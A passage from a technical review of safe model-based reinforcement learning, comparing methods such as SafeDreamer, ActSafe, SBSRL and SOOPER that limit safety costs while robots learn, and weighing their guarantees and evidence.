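The robust planner cut violations by about 90% or more on the easier layouts, but by only 62% for the Point robot on the harder one. Its return was slightly lower than the other planners', because the quickest route to a goal often runs through a danger zone. On the Point robot's easier layout, it converged after 10,000 steps, half of them random, while TRPO-Lagrangian, a model-free method, needed 4 million. That is a 400-fold reduction, though the paper reports 40-fold. Part of the reduction may come from better inputs, since Liu and colleagues replaced the simulated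 distance sensor with the relative positions of objects, which are easier for a model to predict.

Repeated averaging can also turn safe sequences into an unsafe one. If half of the selected sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. Later rounds usually settle on one side, but sometimes not before the planner has to act. The robust planner reduces this risk by executing the best individual sequence, whereas CAP, which searches in a similar way, executes the average.

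### An adjustable price for cost

A safety budget covers a whole episode, and a short plan shows only a small part of it. Many agents therefore train a policy on long-term estimates of reward and cost, and they convert the limit into a price. The price $\lambda$, known as the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of reward the agent gives up for one unit of cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \hat J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(\hat J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

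Here $\hat J_r$ and $\hat J_c$ are the return and the cost that the model predicts. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the cost is above $d$ and lowers it when the cost is below $d$, so the designer does not have to guess the right penalty. But $\lambda$ usually rises only after a policy has exceeded the limit, and the cost tends to swing above and below the limit during training.

Zanger and colleagues reduce this delay by recalculating the multiplier for each small change to the policy, a technique from the model-free method CPO. Their proof of safety involves the largest model error in any state, which cannot be computed. The practical algorithm therefore uses average errors and keeps to the limit only approximately.

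They tested it on three simulated tasks. In the first, a four-legged robot runs between walls that it can knock over. In the second, a half-cheetah has to keep its distance from a moving object ahead, and in the third, a four-legged robot runs in a circle inside a corridor. They counted real steps and also added up the safety cost until each method had a policy that met the limit and reached a set return.

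| Total cost in training (thousands) | Zanger and colleagues | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
| Behind a moving object | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Circle in a corridor | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

This is strong evidence that a model can reduce harm during training, because every method had to reach the same return. Total harm was 14 to 29 times lower in two of the tasks, but only 42% lower than CPO's in the moving-object task. If the model-based agent needed at least ten times fewer steps there, it did about six times as much harm per step as CPO. Zanger and colleagues found that their agent kept to the limit slightly less well during training than the model-free methods did. They attribute this to poor early estimates of long-term reward and cost, which are less accurate when imagined rollouts are short.

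The agent uses ensemble disagreement to limit the length of its rollouts. When a fixed schedule replaced this rule, the estimates often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. The experiments included only four runs of the new method and two of each of the others, and the agent was given the cost function rather than learning it. Early trials on Safety Gym went badly, partly because the robots' sensors there do not reveal the full state.

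Agents based on Dreamer, whose internal state keeps track of past observations, can cope with this. One of them is LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova, Curi and Krause introduced in 2022. According to Huang and colleagues, it combines the original Dreamer with a multiplier and a Bayesian treatment of the world model, which represents uncertainty by drawing several plausible versions of the model. LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the penalty. If $\Delta$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty and the new price are

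$$\lambda\Delta+\frac{\mu}{2}\Delta^2,\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\mu\Delta$$

as long as $\lambda+\mu\Delta$ is not negative. Otherwise the price returns to zero. The weight $\mu$ never decreases during training. Because of the squared term, large overruns are punished more than proportionally.

### SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer, by Huang and colleagues, adds cost predictions to DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, and comes in planning and policy-training variants. The planning variant chooses each action as follows:

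1. Compress the latest camera image into the model's internal state.
2. Draw 500 random sequences of 15 actions and predict the reward and cost at every step.
3. Work out what each sequence would cost over a whole episode at the same average rate, and label it safe if the result is below the limit.
4. If enough sequences are safe, rank those by predicted reward. If not, rank all of them by predicted cost, lowest first.
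5. Draw new sequences close to the best ones, and repeat from step 2 until there have been six rounds.
6. Draw a sequence from the final distribution, execute its first action, and start again with the next image.

The test at step 3 is strict. With a limit of 2 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a 15-step sequence passes only if its total predicted cost is below 0.03. Huang and colleagues could not set the limit to zero, because the model predicts a very small cost even in safe states and every sequence might then fail.

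To account for dangers more than 15 steps away, a second planning variant ranks the safe sequences by reward minus $\lambda$ times an estimate of long-term cost. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the actual simulator as its model but did not estimate cost beyond the end of the plan. It struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles, which suggests that short plans can be unsafe even with a perfect model, although this planner searched fewer sequences, 150 in each round.

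Planning at every step is slow, so the third variant, BSRP-Lag, trains a policy on rollouts generated by the world model. It follows the same loop as Dreamer but adds cost. The world model predicts the cost of each step in a 15-step rollout, and an extra network estimates the cost beyond the last step, as Dreamer does for reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase reward and reduce cost, weighting cost by a Lagrange multiplier that it updates with the augmented Lagrangian method.

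The planning variant with a multiplier sets that multiplier from the cost of real episodes, while BSRP-Lag sets its multiplier from the cost the model predicts in imagined ones. If the model underestimates cost, BSRP-Lag also lowers its multiplier, and the error lasts until new data correct the model.

Planning without a multiplier earned more reward among moving obstacles, perhaps because it predicts their movements again at each step. In a box-pushing task, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push the box quickly, which the planners had difficulty learning to do. All variants depended on the quality of the world model. SafeDreamer's cost reduction varied greatly with the size of the model's internal state and with the part of training that makes the model reproduce images.

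On five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images, BSRP-Lag earned about the same reward as LAMBDA after 2 million real steps, with a 94.3% lower safety cost. Huang and colleagues calculated this from test episodes with the trained policies, so it does not directly measure the total harm during training. They also report that SafeDreamer behaved safely from the beginning of training, but its first data came from a random policy.

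SafeDreamer also had very low costs in other environments. In the car-racing game, it earned a return of 763 at a cost of 0.04, while DreamerV3, which ignores cost, earned 775 at a cost of 580. The loss of return was larger on a more realistic racing circuit, where the cost fell from 56 to 0.4 and the return fell by a fifth.

### A conflicting comparison

When As and colleagues tested their own agent, ActSafe, they reran LAMBDA and BSRP-Lag and found the opposite ranking, with BSRP-Lag generally worse on both safety and return. The two experiments differ in many ways.

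| | Huang and colleagues | As and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit per episode | 2 | 25 |
| Real steps | 2 million | 5 million |
| Start of training | Random data | 200,000 steps that do not count towards safety |
| Camera views | Front and rear | Original Safety Gym set-up |
| Robots | Point and Car | Point |
| Amount of training per real step | Each agent's own settings | Fixed ratio, for a fair comparison |
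| Main safety measure | Cost after training | Cost during training |

The cost limit is the most obvious possible explanation. Huang and colleagues lowered LAMBDA's limit from its usual 25 to 2 but kept most of the agent's other settings, so some of the 94.3% may reflect how badly those settings suit a very strict limit. Conversely, the fixed ratio in the second experiment, which also left out SafeDreamer's planning variants, may have given BSRP-Lag less training than it needs.

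Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. Both teams also had a stake in the result, and each found the other's agent worse. Huang and colleagues were testing their own agent against LAMBDA, and As was the first author of the LAMBDA paper. The 94.3% is therefore good evidence that SafeDreamer can reach a very low cost under a strict limit, but poor evidence that it is safer than LAMBDA in general. A fair test would run both agents at both limits, with the same cameras and equal effort on tuning.

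Another experiment by As and colleagues suggests that the two agents share a weakness. They replaced ActSafe's optimiser with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, which BSRP-Lag also uses. The modified agent repeatedly exceeded the limit while learning, even with the data from the warm-up period. The original optimiser, which is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit, led to far fewer unsafe episodes and a slightly lower return. As and colleagues therefore count both LAMBDA and SafeDreamer among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning.

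### A threshold that follows the policy

Choosing a limit is difficult even for a single agent. Early in training, a strict limit can rule out almost every plan, while a loose one lets the agent take risks it could avoid later. SPOWL, which Latyshev and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore sets the planner's limit according to the agent's current abilities.

SPOWL first trains a cautious policy with an augmented Lagrangian and a limit of 0.1. Before each action, it runs this policy several times in the world model and averages the predicted reward and cost. A plan qualifies only if its reward is at least as high as the average and its cost is no higher. For example, if the policy's rollouts average a reward of 10 and a cost of 0.4, a plan with a reward of 12 and a cost of 0.3 qualifies, but one with a reward of 15 and a cost of 0.5 is rejected because its cost is above the average. The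 cost threshold tightens as the policy becomes safer.

SPOWL then compares the first action of the best plan with the action the policy would take. It executes the planned action only if that action's estimated long-term reward is at least as high and its estimated long-term cost is no higher. Otherwise it follows the policy. This limits the damage from a poor plan, because the policy does not need to predict future states when it acts.

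The world model learns only what it needs to predict rewards, costs and their long-term totals, whereas SafeDreamer's also learns to reproduce its observations. This should reduce the mismatch between accurate prediction and good decisions, but it could be a disadvantage with camera images, which SafeDreamer benefited from learning to reproduce.

Latyshev and colleagues report that SPOWL came close to zero violations on a range of Safety-Gymnasium tasks and did better than versions without the adaptive parts. But its threshold is relative, so early in training a plan can be safer than the policy and still exceed any acceptable limit. Both comparisons also rely on learned estimates of cost, so if SPOWL has not learned that a place is dangerous, both the plan and the policy can lead there.

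## Acting in the real environment while the model is uncertain

SafeDreamer, SPOWL and many other safety-constrained agents can exceed the cost limit in real episodes while still learning. A stricter aim is to stay within that limit in every real episode, including the earliest, when the model is least accurate. Methods with this aim let the agent run a policy in the real environment only if the policy is safe under every dynamics model that still fits the data.

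### Safe under every plausible model

The rule needs a calibrated model. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the model gives a predicted next state $\mu_n(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$, where $n$ is the number of episodes so far. The plausible dynamics are all the functions $f$ that stay within the error bounds:

$$\mathcal{M}_n=\big\{f:\ |f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s \text{ and } a\big\}$$

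The factor $\beta_n$ sets the width of the bounds and must be large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\mathcal{M}_n$ contains the true dynamics $f^*$ after every episode. The agent chooses only from $\mathcal{S}_n$, the set of policies whose worst-case cost, $\max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}J_c(\pi,f)$, is within the budget $d$. If $f^*$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}_n$, a policy's true cost cannot exceed its worst-case cost, so every policy in $\mathcal{S}_n$ is safe.

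Data shrink $\mathcal{M}_n$, which lowers the worst-case costs and lets more policies qualify, but the agent has to collect the right data. Suppose a smooth metal plate covers part of the walkway and offers a shorter route to the door. Crossing it takes five steps, 30 centimetres from the drop. Under the robot's current model, the robot might slip sideways by anything from 0 to 10 centimetres with each step on the metal. In the worst case it slips 50 centimetres in total and falls, so the shortcut does not qualify. A robot that only tries to make deliveries will keep to the ordinary floor and never collect the data that could show whether the shortcut is safe.

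The robot could instead take one step onto the plate and one step back. Under every plausible model it would slip by at most 20 centimetres, which is safe. The detour brings no reward, but it lets the robot measure how slippery the metal is. If a few such visits narrow the estimated slip to between 3 and 5 centimetres per step, the robot can slip by at most 25 centimetres while crossing, so the shortcut also counts as safe.

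An agent that must stay safe has to explore both to find reward and to enlarge the set of policies it can certify as safe. As et al. point out that exploration rules designed to find reward do not serve the second purpose. One such rule is optimism, which assumes the best about whatever is uncertain.

### Two early versions

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues begin with a policy that can stabilise a system only near its target. A policy's region of attraction is the set of states from which it reliably brings the system back to the target. The algorithm identifies part of this region with a Lyapunov function, a kind of distance from the target that has to shrink at every step. It takes informative measurements inside the region, updates the model and then certifies a larger region. As and colleagues object that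 the method assumes access to a simulator that can generate the outcome of any chosen action, and so does not suit an agent that has to run through whole episodes.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to an agent that plans before each action. Gaussian processes provide error bounds around the whole predicted path, and everything within those bounds must satisfy the safety constraints. Each plan must also end in a set of states where the agent is known to have a safe action. If the agent later fails to find a new plan, it can complete the old one and stay safe from there. Such planners take a lot of computation to run in real time and don't guarantee good final performance, according to As and colleagues.

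### ActSafe: exploring where the model is least certain

ActSafe, the agent of As and colleagues, applies the rule to complete policies. During its exploration phase it ignores the task and picks the certified policy that should pass through the most uncertain situations:

$$\pi_n=\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\left[\sum_{t}\lVert\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right]$$

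The agent explores optimistically, assuming the plausible dynamics that would lead to the most informative states. It remains pessimistic about safety, because it chooses only from $\mathcal{S}_n$, the set of policies that pass the worst-case test. After a fixed number of episodes, it stops seeking informative states and maximises reward among the policies that pass the test.

In the theoretical version, a policy can also qualify by resembling one that has already qualified. For example, when the budget is 25 and a certified policy has a worst-case cost of 18, a new policy may join the set if its different actions can add at most 7. How much they can add depends on how quickly the dynamics and the cost can change from one state or action to the next.

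As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that after a finite number of exploratory episodes the agent can find a policy whose return is almost the best among those it can reach through a series of certified steps. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, limits on how fast the dynamics and cost can change, and random disturbances that are Gaussian and independent from step to step. It also assumes that the true dynamics belong to a family of smooth functions of limited complexity, for which a Gaussian process gives valid error bounds.

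The theorem is of little use for predicting how long exploration will take. The number of episodes it requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64. Halving the permitted shortfall in return multiplies the number of episodes by at least four.

The tests closest to the theory use Gaussian processes on two small simulated systems: a pendulum with a speed limit, and a pole on a cart that has to stay near the middle of its track. ActSafe explored for ten episodes, then used its model to plan how to swing the pole upright. It incurred no cost while exploring. A version that relied on the model's average prediction and OPAX, an exploration method with no safety constraint, both incurred cost but achieved higher final rewards. Even in these tests, ActSafe only approximated the worst case by simulating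 random trajectories and taking the one with the highest cost, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of Dreamer-style world models. It approximates the worst case by adding a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost, as CAP does. It then improves the policy with a log barrier. If $P(\pi)$ is the pessimistic cost of policy $\pi$, the optimiser maximises

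$$J_r(\pi)+\eta\log\big(d-P(\pi)\big)$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return and $\eta$ is a small weight. As $P(\pi)$ approaches the budget, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity. The optimiser therefore turns back before it reaches the limit.

Apart from the warm-up period, ActSafe had a much lower safety cost during training than LAMBDA on the Safety Gym tasks, and a slightly lower reward. CERL, an earlier agent by As and colleagues, stayed within the cost budget throughout training on similar tasks, while LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to come within it. CERL evaluates each policy using the model in its ensemble that predicts the worst outcome, but it does not explore to enlarge its safe set.

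As and colleagues tested what deliberate exploration adds by removing the hints that normally guide the robot to its goal in three Safety Gym tasks. ActSafe earned far more reward than a version that optimized only for reward, and it exceeded the safety limit only once.

A safety constraint can speed up exploration. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, OPAX needed 1.25 million steps to explore enough, while ActSafe succeeded with 1 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had a much smaller area to search and so found the rewarding states sooner. This advantage depends on the reward lying inside the area that the agent can certify as safe.

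### SBSRL: checking a finite number of models

No computer can search through every function in $\mathcal{M}_n$, so practical agents approximate the worst case and usually lose the guarantee in the process. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried to preserve it. Their method, SBSRL, draws $M$ random dynamics functions from a Gaussian process before learning starts. After every episode it trims each function wherever it goes outside the current error bounds. A policy may run only if it meets a tightened budget in all of them:

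$$J_c(\pi,f^m)\le d-\Delta\qquad\text{for } m=1,\dots,M$$

The budget has to be tighter because none of the samples will match the true dynamics exactly. With enough samples, however, one of them will probably be within a small distance $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere. If $\Delta$ is at least as large as the difference in cost that such a mismatch can cause, a policy that meets the tightened budget in the closest sample will meet the original budget in reality. Vignola and colleagues use

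$$\Delta=\frac{\zeta\sqrt{k}\;T^2\,C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

where $k$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the episode length, $C_{\max}$ the largest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the size of the random disturbances. The factor $T^2$ has the same origin as the squared term in the simulation lemma. Disturbances appear in the denominator because they blur the difference between two nearly identical predictions.

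In an invented example with four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and disturbances of 0.1, $\Delta$ is 200,000 times $\zeta$. Giving up only one unit of the budget would require the closest sample to match the true dynamics to within 0.000005 everywhere. If the bound on the complexity of the unknown part of the dynamics is 2, a 95% guarantee takes at least 8,900 samples, even before the required closeness is taken into account. The experiments use 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical number can be very large and report that far fewer samples work in practice, but the proof does not cover such small numbers.

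Checking a path against each of even a few sampled models gives more protection than checking it against their average. Suppose three sampled models predict that the robot will slip by 2, 4 and 6 centimetres per step on the metal plate. The average is 4 centimetres per step, or 20 over five steps, so a path 25 centimetres from the drop looks safe. But if the third model is right, the robot slips by 30 centimetres and falls.

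Vignola and colleagues tested this on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, with five runs of each method. The agent that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and came close to the best possible return. In these tests, it drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following one sampled function through the episode, and the proof does not cover this shortcut. In a separate comparison, the sampling method from the proof gave similar returns and also had no violations.

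SBSRL also explores differently from ActSafe. It pursues reward from the start but requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of model uncertainty. The requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it. When no certified policy can meet it any more, the agent has little left to learn safely and stops exploring. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first. The minimum needs tuning because too high a value ends exploration early.

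For larger tasks, SBSRL uses an ensemble of five neural networks and requires the policy to be safe in each. Vignola and colleagues tested this on a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a tyre. They limited the kinetic energy the car could lose in collisions, but allowed light contact. In each of three runs, the car started with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy and then learned for 75 episodes. It improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that used the ensemble's average lost more energy in collisions.

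### SOOPER: a cautious policy that takes over

ActSafe and SBSRL certify a whole policy before an episode begins. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) introduced SOOPER, which can start an episode with an uncertified policy. It checks each action just before taking it and switches to a cautious prior policy when necessary.

At step $t$, the learned policy proposes an action $a_t$. SOOPER carries it out only if

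$$\underbrace{\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i}_{\text{cost so far}}+\ \gamma^t\,\underbrace{Q(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{pessimistic future cost}}<d$$

Otherwise the prior policy chooses the action. The function $Q$ estimates the cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the prior policy, including a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

Here is an invented episode in which the race car has a budget of 10. Discounting is left out to keep the arithmetic simple.

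| Step | Proposed action | Cost so far | Pessimistic future cost | Total | Who drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerate towards the goal | 0 | 4 | 4 | Learned policy |
| 20 | Steer into a gap between tyres | 0 | 7 | 7 | Learned policy |
| 30 | Continue after brushing a tyre | 3 | 6 | 9 | Learned policy |
| 31 | Cut the next corner at full speed | 3 | 8 | 11 | Prior policy |

At step 31, the proposed action would bring the total to 11, so the prior policy takes over. The check at step 30 had allowed for this handover by estimating, on pessimistic assumptions, that continuing for one step and then following the prior policy would add no more than 6, for a total of at most 9. Each check tests whether the agent could still hand over after one more step and stay within budget, so the agent should not find out too late that its budget has run out.

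The agent can become less cautious as its model improves. Suppose that the future cost of 8 at step 31 consists of a predicted cost of 5 and an uncertainty penalty of 3. If data from later episodes reduce the penalty to 1, the future cost falls to 6 and the total for the same action falls to 9, so the learned policy may cut the corner.

A takeover keeps the agent within the budget but usually lowers its reward, because the prior policy is cautious. SOOPER therefore trains the learned policy to avoid takeovers by ending an imagined rollout when the prior policy would take over. The final reward of the rollout is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would receive from there.

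Suppose the learned policy would earn 50 by cutting the corner at full speed, 35 by taking it more slowly, and 20 if the prior policy took over. If imagined rollouts continued past the takeover, the learned policy would be trained on the 50 and would keep proposing an action that the check rejects in the real environment. When the rollout ends at the takeover, cutting the corner earns only 20, so the policy learns to slow down and earn 35. Ending the rollout there also makes the constrained problem an unconstrained one that standard algorithms can solve without a Lagrange multiplier.

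Wendl and colleagues tested the effect of ending imagined rollouts early by letting them continue instead. On the cart-pole and race-car tasks, the agent's costs stayed high when rollouts continued but fell when they ended early. With early endings, the agent also relied less and less on the prior policy.

SOOPER adds an uncertainty bonus to the imagined reward, so it explores while it learns the task. Wendl and colleagues prove that the average return lost to learning per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows. ActSafe's theorem covers only the policy after exploration, so returns during exploration may be poor.

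In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies with altered physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then let the agents learn under the true physics. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit in all five. In each task, its reward was about as high as, or higher than, that of any other method that stayed within the limit. But each cost figure is an average over 128 trajectories, so a few very bad ones might not show.

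The prior policy also affects how quickly the agent learns. In a navigation task with a small goal, SOOPER used a prior policy that had learned to reach a larger goal. A competing method started from the same policy but used a simple braking rule as its fallback. It also stayed within the limit but learned more slowly. A prior policy that can do part of the task keeps collecting relevant data after it takes over, whereas a braked robot learns little.

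Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real race car, the same kind that Vignola and colleagues used. Three tyres stood in front of the goal. The car received 60 commands per second, with delays in both the controls and the position measurements. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. In five runs, the car stayed within the safety limit throughout learning and ended with about twice the prior policy's reward. The reward measures progress towards the goal and time spent there, minus penalties for forceful or abrupt control. The car also improved safely in a second experiment, where the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

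### Conformal and certifiable variants

ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER limit the expected cost of an episode. Some methods from 2026 instead impose a condition at every step and set the condition's safety margin by conformal calibration, which uses the model's past errors.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, use a barrier function $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A planner proposes an action, and a filter changes it as little as possible so that the predicted next state satisfies

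$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha_b)\,h(s_t)+m$$

The constant $\alpha_b$, 0.7 in the experiments, limits how fast the agent may approach the edge. If $h$ is now 0.5, then at the next step it must be at least 0.15 plus the margin $m$. The margin widens after a model error larger than $m$ and narrows after a smaller one, so it can adjust as the model learns.

Zhou and colleagues simulated a cart-pole and a quadrotor drone 100 times each. A run counted as safe only if the system stayed inside the safe region throughout training.

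| Method | Safe cart-pole runs | Safe quadrotor runs |
|---|---|---|
| LC³, which has no safety condition | 0% | 0% |
| Barrier condition without a margin | 19% | 0% |
| Barrier condition with the conformal margin | 100% | 98% |

The margin made a large difference because the agent without it tended to cross the edge slightly. On the cart-pole, that agent's lowest value of $h$ averaged only −0.013. The task was also easier than learning from scratch, since the agent started with the correct form of the equations of motion and had to correct errors in masses, lengths and, for the drone, the wind.

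These results are much better than the guarantee, which allows a 2% chance of failure at each step. At that rate, if failures were independent, about 64% of 50-step episodes would contain at least one.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) presents ReCORS, which uses the learned model and conformal margins to calculate which states the system might reach in the next $K$ steps, then checks at a chosen confidence level whether they all lie in the safe region. A neural network approximates the margins, so training can adjust the policy to pass the check while a model-free algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization increases the reward. But passing the check does not rule out an accident at step $K+1$, unless the designer excludes from the safe region any state in which an accident is already inevitable.

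### What the guarantees depend on

The proofs for ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER all rely on knowledge that the agent cannot obtain safely. SOOPER's proof, for example, assumes known limits on how quickly the dynamics, reward and cost can change, and a known bound on the complexity of the dynamics. If the designer sets these limits too low, the error bounds will be too narrow and may exclude the true dynamics. If they are too high, few policies will qualify as safe. The agent cannot confirm the limits using data from the safe area, because the dynamics may change more abruptly outside it.

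The starting policy must also meet demanding conditions. SBSRL's proof requires a policy that stays below the budget by some margin under every model that is plausible before learning starts. SOOPER's proof requires the prior policy to be at least as safe as the best policy from every state, including states the prior policy would never enter on its own. For example, a prior policy that always drives slowly may be unable to recover from a skid, yet it could have to take over during one.

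The guarantees also assume that the system is reset before every episode. In the race-car experiments, somebody can put the car back at the start, but a delivery robot in a busy building can't always be reset. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both describe learning without resets as an open problem.

A limit on expected cost permits occasional disasters, and SOOPER's check, which looks at the cost actually incurred so far, can also let the expected cost exceed the limit. Suppose the budget is 10, and a risky pass between two tyres costs 18 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its expected cost is 9, so the check allows it. If the first pass costs nothing, the check allows a second of the same kind. The expected cost of the episode is therefore 9 plus half of 9, or 13.5, even if the model is perfect. This appears to contradict the safety theorem as Wendl and colleagues state it. Their experiments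 show no such overrun, but the point is worth examining before using SOOPER where the cost of a single action can vary widely.

Neural networks weaken the guarantees further. The proofs need error bounds that hold for every state and action at once, and an ensemble does not provide them, as Khan and Šiljak's tests on a slippery floor showed. Vignola and colleagues say that their neural version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it. As and colleagues concede that the conditions behind CERL's optimiser are hard to meet realistically, which makes a general guarantee of safe exploration practically impossible.

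For the larger tasks, the evidence for these methods therefore comes from experiments. These are encouraging because they include a physical machine and measure cost throughout learning. But they cover only a few runs in which collisions do little damage, and some don't count the harm done while collecting the initial data. In SBSRL's simulated tests, the policy that collected these data may have been unsafe. Andreas Krause co-authored ActSafe, SBSRL, SOOPER and both of the early methods, so tests by other groups would add a lot to the evidence.

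### Safe policies that the agent cannot reach

Even if all the assumptions hold, an agent may never find the best safe policy. Suppose the metal plate on the walkway lies only 8 centimetres from the drop. The robot might slip up to 10 centimetres on its first step, so it cannot be sure that even a brief visit to the plate is safe. If the true slip is 1 centimetre, the five-step crossing is safe, but the robot has no safe way to discover this.

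The optimality theorems for ActSafe and SBSRL compare the final policy only with policies that the agent can reach. For ActSafe, these are the policies it can certify in a given number of expansions from its starting set, with a small safety margin at each expansion. For SBSRL, they are the policies connected to a starting policy by a continuous path along which every intermediate policy is safe by some margin. A car that can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right may have no such path between the two routes, because gradually changing one into the other would at some point send the car into the obstacle. If its starting policy passes on the left, the theorem does not guarantee that it will find a better route on the right.

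The required margin can itself create gaps. If the only path to a better policy goes through policies that use almost the whole budget, a larger margin blocks that path. Vignola and colleagues note that smaller margins can join regions that would otherwise be separate, but require more samples and more exploration.

SOOPER's theorem gives a stronger guarantee, since it compares the agent with the best safe policy overall. This guarantee depends on stronger assumptions about the prior policy, which must be at least as safe as the best policy from every state and must also vary its actions at random. On the narrow plate, a prior policy that sometimes stepped onto the metal would be hard to certify.

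The missing knowledge then has to come from outside. An engineer could measure the friction of the plate, or hold the robot on a safety line while it takes its first steps there. A second starting policy known to be safe on the far side of a gap would also help, because the agent could explore from both.

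## What happens to final performance

A robot that cannot certify that the metal plate is safe keeps taking the long way round, so its final policy earns less than it could. Model-based safe learning can lower the final return in three ways. The model may be wrong about which policy is best. The agent may keep its predicted cost below the budget in case the prediction is too low. And it takes more data to show that a policy meets a strict limit than to find one that earns a high return. More data reduces all three losses, except where the model's errors come from how it is built.

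The agents described so far lost very different amounts of performance, from almost none for SafeDreamer in the car-racing game to one apple in three for ReQueST. None of these experiments separates the causes of the loss.

### From model error to lost return

Suppose the model's forecast of the return is within $\Delta$ of the truth for every policy. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that is really best and $\hat\pi$ the one that is best in the model. Then

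$$J(\pi^*)\le\hat J(\pi^*)+\Delta\le\hat J(\hat\pi)+\Delta\le J(\hat\pi)+2\Delta$$

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because $\hat\pi$ scores highest in the model. An agent that chooses its policy using only the model therefore loses at most $2\Delta$ in performance.

In a small maze, enough data brings $\Delta$ down to zero. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, describes a task of this kind in which Dyna and the model-free method Q-learning both reached an optimal policy. Dyna needed 62,000 steps of experience and Q-learning 531,000, though Dyna used about six times as much computation. When the model is a neural network instead of a table, $\Delta$ may level off above zero because the network cannot represent the dynamics exactly or because training leaves out something important. Early neural-network models often had this problem, which is why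 model-based methods had a reputation for learning quickly but reaching poor final performance.

### Comparisons without safety limits

DreamerV3 did much to change that reputation. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) tested it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3 outscored the model-free agents Rainbow and IQN on 57 Atari games, and several specialised model-free agents on robot control.

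Most of these comparisons stop after a fixed number of steps, so they don't show each agent's final performance. The control tasks stop at 500,000 or 1 million steps, when a slower agent may still be improving. DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in 3D spaces, provides better evidence about final performance. DreamerV3 scored higher there after 100 million frames than the model-free agents IMPALA and R2D2+ did after a billion steps.

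TD-MPC2 is the other leading model-based agent. It plans three steps ahead in a compressed internal state and adds a learned estimate of the return beyond that. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it and its predecessor, TD-MPC, with Proximal Policy Optimization and Soft Actor-Critic on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control tasks. Both TD-MPC versions scored higher on average and varied less after 500,000 steps than Soft Actor-Critic did after 1 million and Proximal Policy Optimization did after 10 million.

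But those two model-free agents date from 2017 and 2018, and such agents have improved since. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) introduced MR.Q, which learns to predict the next state and the reward. It uses those predictions only to form a useful internal description of its situation, never to plan or practise. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) then compared MR.Q and another recent model-free agent, SimbaV2, with several planners. All trained for 1 million steps, with ten runs per task.

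| Agent | Plans with a model | Gym | DeepMind Control | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| SimbaV2 | No | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

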